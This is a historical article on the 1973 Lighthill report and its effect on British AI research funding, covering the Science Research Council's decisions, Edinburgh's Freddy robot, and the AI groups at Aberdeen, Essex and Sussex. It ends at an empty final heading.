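# The Lighthill report and British AI research: what lost funding after 1973, and how it returned

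## What the Science Research Council asked Lighthill, and what he told it

The Lighthill report is a survey of artificial intelligence (AI) research that the mathematician Sir James Lighthill wrote in 1972 for Britain's Science Research Council (SRC). The council published it in 1973 with four commentaries by other scientists. Lighthill saw some promise in advanced automation and in computer models of the brain, but he judged that the work meant to connect the two, above all the building of robots, had failed. Many histories of the field treat his criticism as a major cause of the British "AI winter" of the 1970s, a period when confidence in AI and money for it fell sharply. Large-scale public funding returned in 1983 with the Alvey Programme, a scheme of joint industrial and academic research in information technology. Accounts differ on how deep the cuts between the report and Alvey were,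 and on how many would have happened anyway.

### How the council paid for AI

The SRC was the main public funder of British university science. Scientists applied to it for grants, and specialist committees assessed the applications. These committees answered to a small number of boards. AI had no committee of its own. Most of its money came from the Engineering Board, through the Computing Science Committee. Psychologists who studied thought and language applied to the Biological Sciences Committee, which belonged to the Science Board.

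This arrangement came under strain as applications multiplied. Lighthill explained in *Artificial Intelligence* (1972) that there were now so many, from so many disciplines, that the council needed a view of the field as a whole. John McCarthy, a Stanford computer scientist who was one of the field's founders and a critic of the report, wrote more bluntly in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted help deciding whether to grant requests for AI money.

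An SRC grant had helped to set up the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh, the largest British AI group, in the 1960s. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), by the early 1970s the council feared that British AI was not producing the results its practitioners had promised, and members of the Edinburgh department were quarrelling with each other.

The council's own computer specialists took a more favourable view. A long-range panel of computer professionals contributed a report to the policy review that the Computing Science Committee completed in 1972 for its whole subject. The panel recommended special encouragement for "machine intelligence", by which it meant the side of AI concerned with machines and not with human thought. The topics it listed included computational logic, the analysis of real scenes and the use of robots as an analytical tool.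 Within a year, the SRC had both the panel's report and Lighthill's, which called robot research a failure. Lighthill expected the council to consult both.

### The commission

Brian Flowers, the council's chairman, wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. His letter contained the phrase "plausible charlatans", which raised a suspicion about the field with Lighthill before he had begun his survey. The historian Jon Agar, who worked from Lighthill's and Michie's papers, argues in *What is science for?* (2020) that the council gave a preliminary steer to a report that only appeared to be independent.

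Flowers had deliberately chosen a reviewer from outside AI. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge, had made his name in fluid dynamics, and had earlier directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, the government's centre for aircraft research. In 1966 he sat on a panel reviewing the Culham Laboratory, Britain's centre for fusion research, and signed a minority report. Agar finds one principle throughout his career, that the best research stays tightly coupled to practical problems. Someone who believed that was unlikely to favour research on robots that stacked toy bricks, whatever Flowers had written to him. Flowers's steer matters for judging how neutral the SRC was, but it probably explains less of the verdict than Lighthill's own convictions do.

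Lighthill wrote to the AI groups at Edinburgh, Sussex, Aberdeen and Essex, and to computer scientists, neurobiologists and language researchers elsewhere. He described his task as recording how AI looked to a lay person after two months of reading and discussion. His expenses show thirty-nine full working days at £12.60 a day, £491.40 in all. The published text names about fifty people whose writings or advice he had used. Donald Michie, who had founded the oldest British AI group, at Edinburgh, pointed out that McCarthy and other leading Americans were on the list only because Lighthill had read their work. Michie also complained that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its robots.

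### Three categories and a verdict

Lighthill sorted AI research by its long-term purpose. Category A, advanced automation, covered machines meant to replace people in specific tasks. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that worked out the likely structure of a chemical compound from mass spectrometer readings. Category C covered computer models of the brain and of psychological processes, such as a simulated network of nerve cells used to test a theory of how the cerebellar cortex functions. Category B was the "bridge" between the two, and B also stood for "building robots". A typical robot moved coloured blocks about on a table top, but Lighthill also put chess programs and much of the work on language in this category.

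Much of Lighthill's argument rested on how he defined category B. He defined a robot as a device that mimics human abilities without trying to replace people in any useful activity. A machine for assembling goods in a factory therefore counted as A, and he thought well of a £40 million Japanese programme to develop such machines. The work left in B had, by definition, no direct use, so only its contributions to the other two categories could justify its cost. Michie objected that this scheme put a parcel-packing robot in A and a chess-playing computer in B, though researchers might study both for the same reasons. Yet Michie himself had surveyed British computing for the SRC in the mid-1960s and had drawn the subject as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar thinks Lighthill's scheme is so similar that he must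 have taken it, directly or indirectly, from Michie.

Lighthill's main technical argument was about what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program that solves a problem by searching has to consider sequences of choices, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices at each step, there are a million sequences of six steps and a trillion of twelve. Faster computers help little with growth of that kind. Lighthill concluded that programs succeeded only when programmers supplied a large amount of human knowledge about one narrow subject, and that this was evidence against the general-purpose intelligence that category B sought. The general-purpose program, he wrote, "seems as remote as ever". After some twenty-five years of work, the best chess programs played like an English county club player, and robots needed a great deal of computer time just to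 tell everyday objects apart.

Lighthill made one exception, for a program by Terry Winograd of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that held a typed conversation in English about blocks on an imaginary table. He admired the program, but he credited its main achievement to the study of language, and so to category C, and doubted that its method would work for a world larger than a table top.

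Lighthill criticised category A as well as B, and his harshest remarks in the survey about wasted money concern A. He wrote that enormous sums had been spent on machine translation for very little, and that heavy spending on the recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". But A and C had a clear aim and some respectable results, and he allowed them "definite (though not overwhelming) promise".

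### Forecast or recommendation

Lighthill's published text, which Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973) reproduces with all four commentaries, does not call for an end to AI research. Lighthill stated that he was offering "not … any detailed costed recommendations", and he left decisions on projects to the council's boards and committees. Later summaries often turn his report into a call to stop the research. Cole (2017), for example, in a short history of the television series on which Lighthill defended his views, describes him as arguing that the research was a dead end.

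Lighthill's only explicit statement about funding for category B was a prediction that, over the next twenty-five years, such work might lose its prestige through continued failure, "from which a diminution of funding will ultimately follow". He expected A and C meanwhile to move closer to their own fields of application and away from each other, slowly at first, until AI ceased to exist as a single subject. He also remarked that if AI consisted only of A and C, they would deserve separate treatment in research support and in the organisation of departments, an idea relevant to how the SRC later divided its AI funding. He came closest to advising against a particular line of spending when he said he considered the 1970s the wrong decade for a teaching machine that could converse with a pupil in ordinary language.

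Still, a funding body can make a forecast come true, and Lighthill acknowledged that the council's decisions could strongly influence the future of the British part of the field. Some readers took the survey as advice. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, for example, wrote of Lighthill's "recommendation" to support good work in A and C and his "condemnation" of B. Lighthill noted that the public text omitted all his specific comments on British research, so the version that Flowers received may well have been more pointed about particular groups. In the text the SRC printed, Lighthill gave the council a reason to stop funding category B but did not tell it to do so.

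### What the four commentators wanted funded

Sutherland, a professor at Sussex, argued that B should stand for "basic" research, the source of most of the ideas and programming languages that A and C depended on. He asked for five to seven years of generous support for any individual in Britain capable of a real contribution. But he advised against spending a sum such as £1 million at once, because he thought first-class people were scarce and much British work was about seven years behind that of the American laboratories.

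Roger Needham of the Cambridge Computer Laboratory broadly agreed with Lighthill and did not believe that useful by-products could justify category B. But he thought it would be just as disastrous to refuse AI all support as to give it "privileged access to the money tap".

Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked at Edinburgh but separately from Michie, wanted technological projects to be judged like any other development work, by their purpose, cost and chance of success. He based the scientific case for support on cognitive science, the study of thought, language and perception using computer models, and he had some sympathy for Sutherland's version of category B.

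Michie wanted expansion. He cited the long-range panel's recommendation of special encouragement, asked that the Engineering Board keep the machine side of AI, and pressed for an American computer so that British groups could run American programs.

None of the four advisers whose views the SRC chose to print proposed that it stop funding AI, and only Needham came close to sharing Lighthill's opinion of category B. If the council later withdrew from basic AI, it did so without majority support among them.

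### From delivery to publication

Lighthill sent his report to Flowers with a covering letter dated 23 March 1972. They corresponded again in April, and plans followed for a small group, chaired by Flowers, that would include Lighthill, Needham and Sutherland. Needham and Sutherland, who would both comment on the report, were therefore already close to the council's deliberations. The text in circulation today is dated July 1972. In August, Sutherland wrote his comments and Michie wrote a longer rebuttal, which he did not publish. The council discussed the survey in September and decided to print it with replies. This was an unusual step for the SRC, which hoped to stimulate discussion among scientists before it decided how much future support to give and how to allocate it. The Computer History Museum's catalogue dates the printed volume, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Artificial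 intelligence* (1973), to April 1973.

The SRC had Lighthill's conclusions by March 1972, about thirteen months before the public did. A cut or reorganisation decided before then cannot have resulted from his conclusions, although the same doubts that led Flowers to write to him may have prompted it. The report could have influenced decisions made between March 1972 and its publication in April 1973, because the council had already read it. By the summer of 1972, some of the researchers whose grants were at stake had read it too.

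After publication, Lighthill defended his case against Michie, McCarthy and the neuropsychologist Richard Gregory before an audience at the Royal Institution in London, for the BBC television series *Controversy*. The University of Edinburgh's *BBC TV* (2017) dates the debate to June 1973. McCarthy's speaking notes, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), survive in a computer file dated 22 June, which makes 9 May, the date given in some accounts, less likely. Others give 4 July, which is possible but unconfirmed.

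## Edinburgh: the Freddy robot and the break-up of Michie's group

The Edinburgh group had begun to divide before Lighthill wrote to it. Donald Michie, then Reader in Surgical Science, founded the group in 1963 in a flat at 4 Hope Park Square. He had been introduced to computing at Bletchley Park, the wartime code-breaking centre, and had come to believe that people could build machines that think and learn. The university recognised his group as the Experimental Programming Unit in January 1965 and created the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in October 1966.

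### The quarrels before the report

Michie had persuaded two Cambridge scientists to join him: Richard Gregory, a psychologist who studied visual perception, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, a professor of theoretical chemistry who had become interested in how the brain stores and retrieves information. The three jointly held the large SRC grant that paid for the new department, according to Williams, Galanos and Yang in *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh*.

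James Howe, who took over Gregory's laboratory and later led AI at Edinburgh for almost twenty years, recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that Michie was looking for principles for designing intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins hoped that computer models would explain human thought. In *Brain boxes*, the Royal Society archivist Jon Bushell also describes competition for computer time and friction over who should do the administration. Gregory had handled most of the routine duties as chairman of the department. When he left in 1970 for Bristol, where the Medical Research Council was funding a laboratory for him, nobody was eager to take over his paperwork.

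The university responded by turning the department into a School of Artificial Intelligence under a steering committee. Michie's, Longuet-Higgins's and Gregory's old groups each became a department. Bernard Meltzer's automated reasoning group, which wrote programs to prove theorems, joined them as a fourth. By the time Flowers commissioned Lighthill in September 1971, one of the founders had left and Edinburgh had four AI departments instead of one.

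The School had little support elsewhere in the university. The historian James Fleck, whom Agar quotes, thought that its publicity, its concentration of talent and above all its freedom from teaching annoyed departments with heavy teaching loads. Fleck also described Michie's way of running large team projects as "rather swashbuckling".

Howe believes the SRC invited Lighthill to review the field because it had heard about the discord at Edinburgh. The SRC's own explanation was the growing number of applications from many disciplines, and both may be true. But if Howe is even partly right, the quarrels at Edinburgh helped bring about the report, and the later divisions there cannot all be attributed to it.

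### How Freddy II assembled a toy car

Michie's group first experimented with simulating the physical world inside a computer. Pat Ambler, one of the robot's programmers, recalls in *Robot memories* (2009) that the group then decided a robot with cameras in the real world would be easier. In *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), Michie traced much of the original motivation to Gregory's saying that "the cheapest store of information about the real world is the real world itself".

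The first Freddy (1969) was a television camera with two bumpers, standing on a round platform three feet across. Small wheels under the robot moved the platform beneath it. Freddy learned to recognise irregular objects but had no hand. In May 1971 Stephen Salter, Gregan Crawford and Harry Barrow brought a much larger machine, Freddy 1.5, into use. A table two metres square moved in two directions under a fixed bridge. A hand hung from the bridge, and its two vertical plates, or "palms", could close on an object and lift it. Freddy II was an upgrade of this machine. Its palms could also tilt, and sensors in the wrists measured force, so a program could work out how hard the hand was gripping, how much an object weighed and whether the hand had hit something.

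Two computers ran the robot. A small Honeywell 316 controlled the motors and cameras. The main programs ran on an ICL 4130, which had 128k words of memory (a little under 400 kilobytes) and served other users at the same time. The programmers worked in POP-2, a language that Robin Popplestone and Rod Burstall had designed at Edinburgh.

Freddy II's best-known task was to assemble a wooden toy car and a toy ship from a jumbled heap of parts. Before a run, the programmers taught it what the parts looked like by placing each one under the camera in every position in which it could rest stably. The program found the part's outline and stored it as a description of edges and corners. *A Versatile Computer-Controlled Assembly System* (Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, 1973) arranged these descriptions in a hierarchy, in which each part had several views and each view had its outlines.

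Someone then tipped a box of parts on to the table. Poplog's *The Versatile Assembly Program*, an account by Popplestone, describes the rest of the run. The parts were pale and the table dark, which helped the program separate objects from the background. A wide-angle camera, looking down at a slant, located anything on the table. The table then moved each cluster under a second camera, which looked straight down with a narrower view. The program extracted the outline and compared its edges and corners, and the way they joined, with the stored descriptions. If it found a match, the hand picked up the part and set it down in a reserved area.

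Often there was no match, because parts lay across one another and their outlines ran together. The program treated any such shape as a heap and had three ways of breaking it up. It first looked for something sticking out that the hand could grasp without hitting other objects. If that failed, the hand grabbed at the whole heap. As a last resort, the program pushed the hand through the heap. After each attempt, the cameras took new images, and the hand removed anything the program could now recognise.

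When all the parts were in the reserved area, the program stopped searching and began to build, relying more on touch than on sight. The programmers had written procedures for common operations, such as fitting a peg into a hole, that used force readings to guide the part in. But they still had to specify the order of work and the positions of the hand, step by step.

Assembling both toys took about 16 hours, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh Freddy Robot (Mid 1960s to 1981)*, which attributes the robot's slow movement to the limited computing power then available to control it. National Museums Scotland, which now owns Freddy II, gives the same time and warns that the surviving film of the task is sped up. The figure is best treated as rough, because both institutions' accounts date from long after the event and may share a source.

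Freddy II is hard to place in Lighthill's scheme. He argued that programs succeeded only where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject, and Freddy II did depend on descriptions and an assembly sequence prepared in advance. But its users could teach it new parts, and it could handle heaps that nobody had arranged. It also did a slow version of a factory job, and Lighthill approved of research on assembly machines for factories.

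Lighthill almost certainly reached his verdict before this result existed. He delivered his survey in March 1972, and both the film and the first paper on the assembly program date from 1973. He had not watched the earlier version at work either. Michie's two accounts agree on this but conflict on whether Lighthill asked to see the robot. In the SRC's volume, Michie complained that Lighthill had not asked to see the robots. In 1990, Michie recalled that Lighthill had asked to see Freddy but did not want anyone to operate it or the project's leaders to explain it.

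### What the council would not pay for

The group had drawn up a seven-year plan for robotics but never formally submitted it, so the SRC never strictly refused it. The SRC did turn down smaller proposals for robot research, despite the assembly result, and these refusals are firmer evidence that it had changed what it was willing to fund. Michie dated the "axeing" of the Freddy project to February 1973. That was two months before Lighthill's report was published but almost a year after Flowers had received it, so the report may well have influenced the decision.

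Michie thought that the SRC had gone back on its own policy. The Computing Science Committee's 1972 review had favoured machine intelligence. He compared the review to a train already on its way when Lighthill's "solitary locomotive" came towards it on the same track, and said that the council had hurriedly shunted the official train aside. His comparison overstates what the review had promised. More national support for the subject did not entitle Edinburgh to any particular grant, and the council could favour machine intelligence in general while doubting an expensive robot project run by a divided School.

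Computers were the other large expense. In his commentary, Michie pleaded for an American time-sharing machine, the DEC System 10. Sussex also wanted costly American hardware, and Bushell suggests that the SRC was worried about the cost. A bigger machine would also have helped Edinburgh's researchers, who quarrelled over access to the existing one, among other things.

Michie took the argument about money to a wider audience in "Machine intelligence in the bicycle shed", which *New Scientist* published on 22 February 1973. The article compared the cost of AI with that of nuclear physics. Its title seems to allude to C. Northcote Parkinson's joke about a committee that approves a nuclear reactor in minutes and then argues at length over a bicycle shed. Michie's complaint about proportion was reasonable, but it did not answer Lighthill's objection that this kind of research would fail however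 much funding it received.

### The Feather committee and the 1974 settlement

The university was considering the School's future while the SRC decided what to fund. The steering committee had not ended the disputes, and the University Court, Edinburgh's governing body, appointed a committee under Professor Norman Feather to review AI. After consulting people inside and outside the university, Feather's committee recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but organise it differently. Howe dates the committee's report to 1974, while other accounts give 1973.

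In 1974 the university abolished the School and put most of the work into a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by Meltzer. The new department kept Freddy, the robot for which Edinburgh's AI group was best known. Michie, who had founded AI research at Edinburgh, received a small unit of his own, the Machine Intelligence Research Unit.

Lighthill was pleased with the outcome and took some of the credit. In November 1982 he wrote to John Kingman, then chairman of the SERC (the renamed SRC), that the "atmosphere engendered by my Report" had allowed the university to proceed with the main work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". Agar found the letter among Lighthill's papers. Lighthill added that John Burnett, then the university's principal, and Michael Swann, a former principal, shared his view. He too blamed the earlier difficulties for the departures of Gregory and Longuet-Higgins.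 He had an obvious interest in showing that his report had done good, but he claimed only that it had made it easier for the university to act.

Howe attributes the Feather review to the School's failure to reduce tensions, so some reorganisation was likely even without Lighthill's report. The report probably had more influence on the form of the reorganisation. Michie had built his position on large, externally funded projects, and once the SRC stopped paying for robots he had much less to bargain with.

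Longuet-Higgins chose to leave for Sussex in 1974. His salary was secure, because he held a Royal Society research professorship from 1968 until he retired in 1988. Bushell thinks Longuet-Higgins's failure to defend the department in his reply to Lighthill cannot have helped his relations with Michie and probably hastened the move. Patrick Hayes, who had worked on automated reasoning in Meltzer's group, went to Essex.

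Other departures had more to do with money. Michie wrote of a "mass exodus" in which the collapse of funding forced trained researchers to leave, most of them to go overseas. Of the five people who wrote the assembly paper, Ambler, Popplestone and Burstall remained at Edinburgh through the 1970s. Chris Brown and Barrow left, and when Popplestone wrote his account of the program, Brown was at Rochester in the United States and Barrow was at Aberdeen. Michie's phrase fits this small group poorly, but it may better describe his own department, since he was writing about researchers whose posts depended on grants.

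### A smaller department that taught

The earlier AI departments had taught only postgraduates. The new one agreed to teach undergraduates as well, which addressed one of the complaints other departments had made about the School. It gave its first undergraduate course, on computational modelling, in 1974–75. An introductory course followed in 1978–79 and a joint degree with linguistics in 1982. No other university had a syllabus the staff could adopt, so they based the courses on their own research.

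That research moved away from robots but did not abandon them. Automated reasoning, cognitive modelling and children's use of computers became major subjects. Howe ran a laboratory in which pupils learned mathematics by writing programs in LOGO, a simple language that could steer a small motorised "turtle" across the floor. Alan Bundy and his colleagues wrote MECHO, a program that solved school mechanics problems stated in English. MECHO reasoned about which step to try next rather than simply searching through all the possible ones. This was one way round the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill had thought damaging, at least within a narrow subject.

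The department produced about 250 publications and some 30 postgraduates from 1975 to 1980. Michie's department alone had listed nearly 80 papers, books and theses for 1968 to 1973. The totals are not strictly comparable, because the later department combined several of the earlier groups, but there is no sign in them that research at Edinburgh collapsed.

By 1979 the department had only four academic staff, according to Williams and colleagues, who connect this with the lean years after Lighthill. But part of the reason was that Burstall and Gordon Plotkin moved to the university's computer science department that same year, taking their work on the theory of computation with them. The figure of four also presumably excludes researchers on temporary grants, who must have written many of the 250 publications. The shortage in the late 1970s seems to have been of permanent posts, which grew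 in number only after 1983.

### Freddy after 1973

Michie wrote that the Freddy project was axed in February 1973, but the robot continued to work for about seven more years. *A Versatile System for Computer-Controlled Assembly*, the fuller paper on the assembly program, by Ambler, Barrow and colleagues, appeared in 1975 under the name of the new department. In the same year Popplestone, Brown, Ambler and Crawford described another use of the robot, in which it moved objects under a stripe of light. A program could work out the flat and cylindrical surfaces that made up an object's shape from the way the stripe fell across it.

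Freddy even got the kind of computer Michie had asked for, a DEC-10, which replaced the ICL 4130. Ambler recalls that Edinburgh's regional computing centre ran it on behalf of the research council. The council, which had turned down Michie's robot proposals, was therefore still paying, at least indirectly, for some of the robot's computing.

Its main work in these years was on RAPT, a programming language that grew out of a difficulty with the toy car. To program an assembly, someone had to specify a long series of positions for the robot's hand. This was tedious, and the resulting program was of little use for any other object. Popplestone, Ambler and Ilona Bellos wanted the programmer to describe how the parts should fit together and the computer to work out the positions.

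A RAPT program consisted of statements about relations between surfaces, edges and points. A programmer might state that the left palm should be against the left side of a block, or that a hole in the block should line up with a peg. Each statement limits where an object can be. A solid object's place is described by six quantities, three for its location and three for the way it is turned. Putting one of its flat faces against a flat face of another object fixes three of them, so the object can still slide in two directions and spin on the spot, but it cannot lift or tilt. Further relations remove the remaining freedom. The first version turned the relations into equations and solved them for the positions of the parts and the hand. A later version worked directly with the geometry.

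By 1980 the language was well developed. Stephen Cameron had connected it to a program for describing solid shapes, and a film made that year shows Freddy carrying out a standard assembly task under its control. Yin Baolin later added vision, so the system could use a camera to check an edge's actual position.

Real parts are never exactly the right size and robots never move exactly as instructed, so in the mid-1980s the researchers tried to make RAPT reason about these errors. The attempt failed because of a combinatorial explosion in the computation required. It is unclear from the University of Edinburgh account whether the problem needed much faster computers or a method that took less computation. Lighthill's warning about combinatorial explosion was sound for this part of robotics, although the earlier research had produced a usable language.

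Edinburgh retired Freddy II in 1980, although some accounts give 1981, and replaced it with a PUMA, an industrial robot arm from the American company Unimation. This is a further sign that the department had not given up robotics. National Museums Scotland displays Freddy II in Edinburgh.

### Michie without a robot

Michie turned to chess and to expert systems, programs that apply the rules of human specialists to a narrow problem. He was particularly interested in how to obtain the rules. He thought the usual method, interviewing the specialist, was a mistake because people with a highly practised skill often cannot say how they do it. He liked the example of a typist who can type the alphabet in a few seconds but needs several minutes to write the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard, and makes mistakes.

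Michie's alternative was to collect examples of specialists' decisions and have a program infer rules that reproduced them. In work on chess with Alen Shapiro, published in 1986, he reported that these rules could also serve as an explanation of the skill, sometimes a fuller one than the expert could give. Michie used this research to argue against Lighthill, because the idea came from combining psychology with computing and Lighthill had wanted researchers in the two subjects to work separately.

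Michie did this work from a much weaker position than he had held in 1970. In 1982 he accepted the university's offer of early retirement, and in 1983 he co-founded the Turing Institute, a centre for AI research in Glasgow.

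## Aberdeen, Essex and Sussex: what was cut and where the money moved

Lighthill wrote to four British AI groups, at Edinburgh, Aberdeen, Essex and Sussex. The Aberdeen group lost its SRC grant and closed, while Essex and Sussex took on staff, including people from Edinburgh. The sociologist James Fleck, in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), describes a shift of resources during a general squeeze on public spending. Many other writers describe something much closer to a shutdown.

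### Aberdeen

Ted Elcock led the AI research at Aberdeen, in a small computer unit. In the late 1960s he, Michael Foster and their colleagues wrote a programming language called Absys. The programmer stated conditions that the answer had to meet, and the system looked for values that met them, whereas most languages of the time required the programmer to spell out every step of a calculation. Absys was an early example of logic programming, an approach that the language Prolog later made popular. The unit depended on the SRC, and it broke up in 1972 after the council refused to renew its grant.

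The Lighthill report was published too late to have caused the closure at Aberdeen, but Flowers had it by the spring of 1972. The year of the closure does not show whether the funder refused to renew Aberdeen's grant before or after that. Grants usually run for some months after such a decision, so the refusal is a little more likely to have come before Flowers had the report.

Aberdeen is weak evidence of the Lighthill report's influence without the SRC's reasons for refusing the money. Even if the refusal came in the summer of 1972, when the council could have acted on Lighthill's conclusions, it might equally have disliked the particular proposal or preferred to concentrate its money in larger centres. The case does show that a British AI group could lose its SRC money before the public controversy began.

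### Growth at Essex and Sussex

AI at Essex grew inside an ordinary computer science department. Michael Brady had been there since 1970. Patrick Hayes and Jim Doran came from Edinburgh, where Doran had written search programs with Michie in the 1960s. Yorick Wilks, who studied how computers could represent the meaning of sentences, arrived in the mid-1970s.

The SRC paid for a project at Essex to read handwritten coding sheets for FORTRAN, then the main programming language for scientific work. Programmers wrote their instructions on these printed forms, one character to a box, and operators typed them on to punched cards. Brady and Richard Bornat wanted a computer to read the forms directly. Handwriting is ambiguous, and a program that examines each mark on its own often cannot tell a zero from a letter O. The Essex program could also use knowledge of FORTRAN. The word FORMAT, for example,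 cannot contain a zero, so a round mark between the F and the R has to be a letter.

Lighthill had written that the recognition of handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach", yet the SRC was supporting work on it at Essex. The Essex researchers used the approach he thought most likely to succeed, which was to give a program detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, and their work had an obvious practical use. Martin Lam, a former civil servant whose 1990 reassessment of the report prompted Michie's reply, thought Lighthill's judgement about handwriting had proved mainly right, with the checking of signatures as the chief exception.

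Sussex built its AI research around psychology and philosophy. Max Clowes became a professor there in 1973 and worked with the philosophers Aaron Sloman and Margaret Boden in a new Cognitive Studies Programme, where arts and social science students could learn to write programs that modelled thought.

Clowes was known for a method of interpreting line drawings of blocks as solid objects. A line may represent an edge that juts towards the viewer, an edge that folds inwards, or the boundary of a surface that hides something behind it. Where several lines meet at a corner, only a few combinations of these meanings are physically possible, and each line must have the same meaning at both ends. These two rules eliminate most interpretations, leaving a program far fewer to search. This helped limit the combinatorial explosion, but only for tidy drawings of flat-sided objects.

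Longuet-Higgins arrived from Edinburgh in 1974 and turned increasingly to vision. His best-known algorithm, published in 1981, was an important result. It recovers the three-dimensional layout of a scene from two views but does not identify what the scene contains, so Bushell is generous in crediting his algorithms with laying the groundwork for much of today's image recognition.

The growth of Sussex is poor evidence of how generously the SRC funded AI. The Royal Society paid Longuet-Higgins's salary, and Clowes's chair was a university post, which did not depend on a research grant being renewed. Sussex would also have been planning the post before Lighthill's report came out. Essex is better evidence because the SRC itself paid for new AI research there after reading the report.

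### How the SRC divided the subject

Lighthill had remarked that categories A and C would deserve separate treatment if AI consisted of nothing else. The SRC moved in that direction by supporting advanced automation separately from computer models of thought and setting up a cognitive science panel for the latter. In his commentary, Longuet-Higgins had proposed cognitive science as the scientific justification for AI, so the panel gave his side of the old Edinburgh argument official standing.

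Nothing equivalent existed for category B. Applicants stressed the usefulness of their work and avoided the word "robot". As a result, some of the research Lighthill had criticised probably continued under other names. The Essex researchers presented their project as a way to save typing, which put it in category A. It might have looked like category B if they had presented it as a study of machine vision.

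Michie called the separation a "shotgun divorce" and thought it did lasting damage. Freddy, for instance, had needed both engineering and psychology. Harry Barrow was a trained psychologist, and James Howe and Stephen Salter had come from the psychology department at Cambridge. Under the new arrangement, such a team had to present its work either as engineering or as the study of the mind. This made mixed projects harder to fund, but not impossible, and Sussex built its whole programme on a mixture of disciplines.

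The change seems to have happened without a formal decision against AI. According to Michie, people in the SRC discussed Lighthill's report in 1972, but nobody referred it to the governing Council for a policy decision, so the SRC officially remained committed to the June review and its support for machine intelligence. Michie also named Sir Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of Britain's General Electric Company, as a Council member who disagreed with Lighthill.

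Lam suggested how a report with no formal standing could still change what committees funded. He had sat on a government board that decided research spending, and had served on a jury in the same period. He recalled that in both groups, sensible people who could not judge a question stayed silent until someone expressed a strong view, and the group then formed its opinion around that view. He thought Lighthill's report had worked in the same way, particularly on the great majority who had not read it, and that its effect was "far more potent" than a literal reading would justify.

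Lam was reasoning by analogy and gave no example of an SRC committee that behaved like this. But his explanation fits the evidence better than an order from above does. Committee members who knew only that an eminent mathematician had criticised AI would have found it easier to turn down an expensive robot than a program that read coding sheets.

### The 1979 panel and new money for robots

The SRC was reconsidering by 1979, when one of its panels found that British robotics research was weak and partly blamed the earlier discouragement of AI. The panel's opinion is harder to dismiss than Michie's because it was criticising its own council's record, though a panel that wants more money for a subject has a reason to emphasise past neglect.

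In a parliamentary answer in July 1979, a minister put the SRC's support for robotics at about £750,000 (Hansard, 1979). He did not say whether this was a yearly figure or the total value of current grants. He added that the council had made special arrangements to survey and co-ordinate existing work and to ask for views on priorities.

A much larger commitment followed within a year or so. In 1980 the SRC launched a £2.5 million industrial robotics programme to encourage universities and companies to develop robots together, another minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1981). *Leapfrogging the opposition into second generation robotics* (1981), a short article in *Sensor Review*, reported that the programme was well under way eighteen months after its announcement, with many promising partnerships.

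The Department of Industry had also allocated about £350,000 to the National Engineering Laboratory for robot development, £305,000 to a research association for robots in foundries and £443,000 to an advisory service for firms. In July 1981 the department and the SRC planned to spend a combined £1.5 million on robotics that financial year, rising to some £4 million by 1983–84 if industry responded well (Hansard, 1981). They had deliberately not fixed how the money would be divided among research, applications, manufacture and consultancy, so it is impossible to say what share of the £4 million the universities could expect.

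The new programme partly vindicated Michie's group. *Sensor Review* noted that sensing played a key part in it. Most factory robots of the time repeated a fixed set of movements, and the "second generation" was supposed to see or feel what it was doing. Freddy II had done both in 1973, although it worked slowly and handled toys. But the SRC was still following Lighthill. It had returned to robots through his category A, which covered automation with a definite industrial purpose and had his approval.

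The programme also complicates the usual dates of the British AI winter. According to an online introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, AI research continued after 1973, but nobody attempted another major activity in the field until September 1982. That is true only if the £2.5 million for robots, announced two years earlier, does not count as AI funding.

### How deep the cuts went

Daniel Crevier, in his 1993 history of AI, writes that British research almost stopped after Lighthill. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook, says the British government used the report as the basis for ending support in all but two universities. Bushell, writing for the Royal Society in December 2025, calls the report's impact "seismic" and believes that funding for basic AI research dried up quickly because of it. *Lighthill 1973 Report*,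 an overview on a computing history website, describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among both academics and the funding body that lasted almost a decade.

The textbook version is the easiest to check, and it is wrong. Public money supported AI at no fewer than three universities: Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. The SRC, not the government, made the decisions, grant by grant. Crevier's claim of a near halt is hard to reconcile with the roughly 250 publications that came out of Edinburgh between 1975 and 1980, or with the recruitment at Essex.

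Bushell's claim is narrower because he is writing about basic research, roughly what Lighthill called category B. The claim is close to the truth for robotics at Edinburgh, at least for new SRC grants. It is less accurate for research on vision, language and reasoning, which continued at all three centres. The SRC could lose confidence in AI as a single subject and still fund parts of it, which seems to be roughly what happened.

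Fleck places the changes in a decade when money was short throughout the public sector. In December 1973 the government announced cuts of £1.2 billion in its spending plans for the following year. Inflation reached about 24 per cent in 1975 and wrecked the system of five-year grant settlements for universities. In 1976 Britain borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and agreed to further cuts. An AI group that could not fill a post in 1976 was in the same position as many physics or history departments. Williams and colleagues link the "lean time" for British AI to Lighthill's report, but do not separate the report's effect from this general shortage.

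The dispute is hard to settle by comparing total spending on AI before and after 1973, because AI had no budget of its own. Anyone adding up the SRC's grants has to decide which ones count, and the totals would vary a great deal depending on whether they included, say, theorem proving, the psychology of language or industrial robots. Some applicants also changed how they described their work after 1973, so a fall in grants for "robots" might partly reflect a change in wording.

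Prices also more than doubled between 1973 and 1979, so the £750,000 that the SRC was giving to robotics in 1979 was worth less than £375,000 at 1973 prices. A group whose grant stayed the same in cash terms could have lost half its real income without anyone deciding to cut its funding.

On the available evidence, Fleck's description fits British AI as a whole better than Crevier's does. But "a shift of resources" understates what happened to some of the people involved. A robot engineer in Edinburgh whose contract had run out did not benefit from funding for a coding-sheet project at Essex.

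### What became of the researchers

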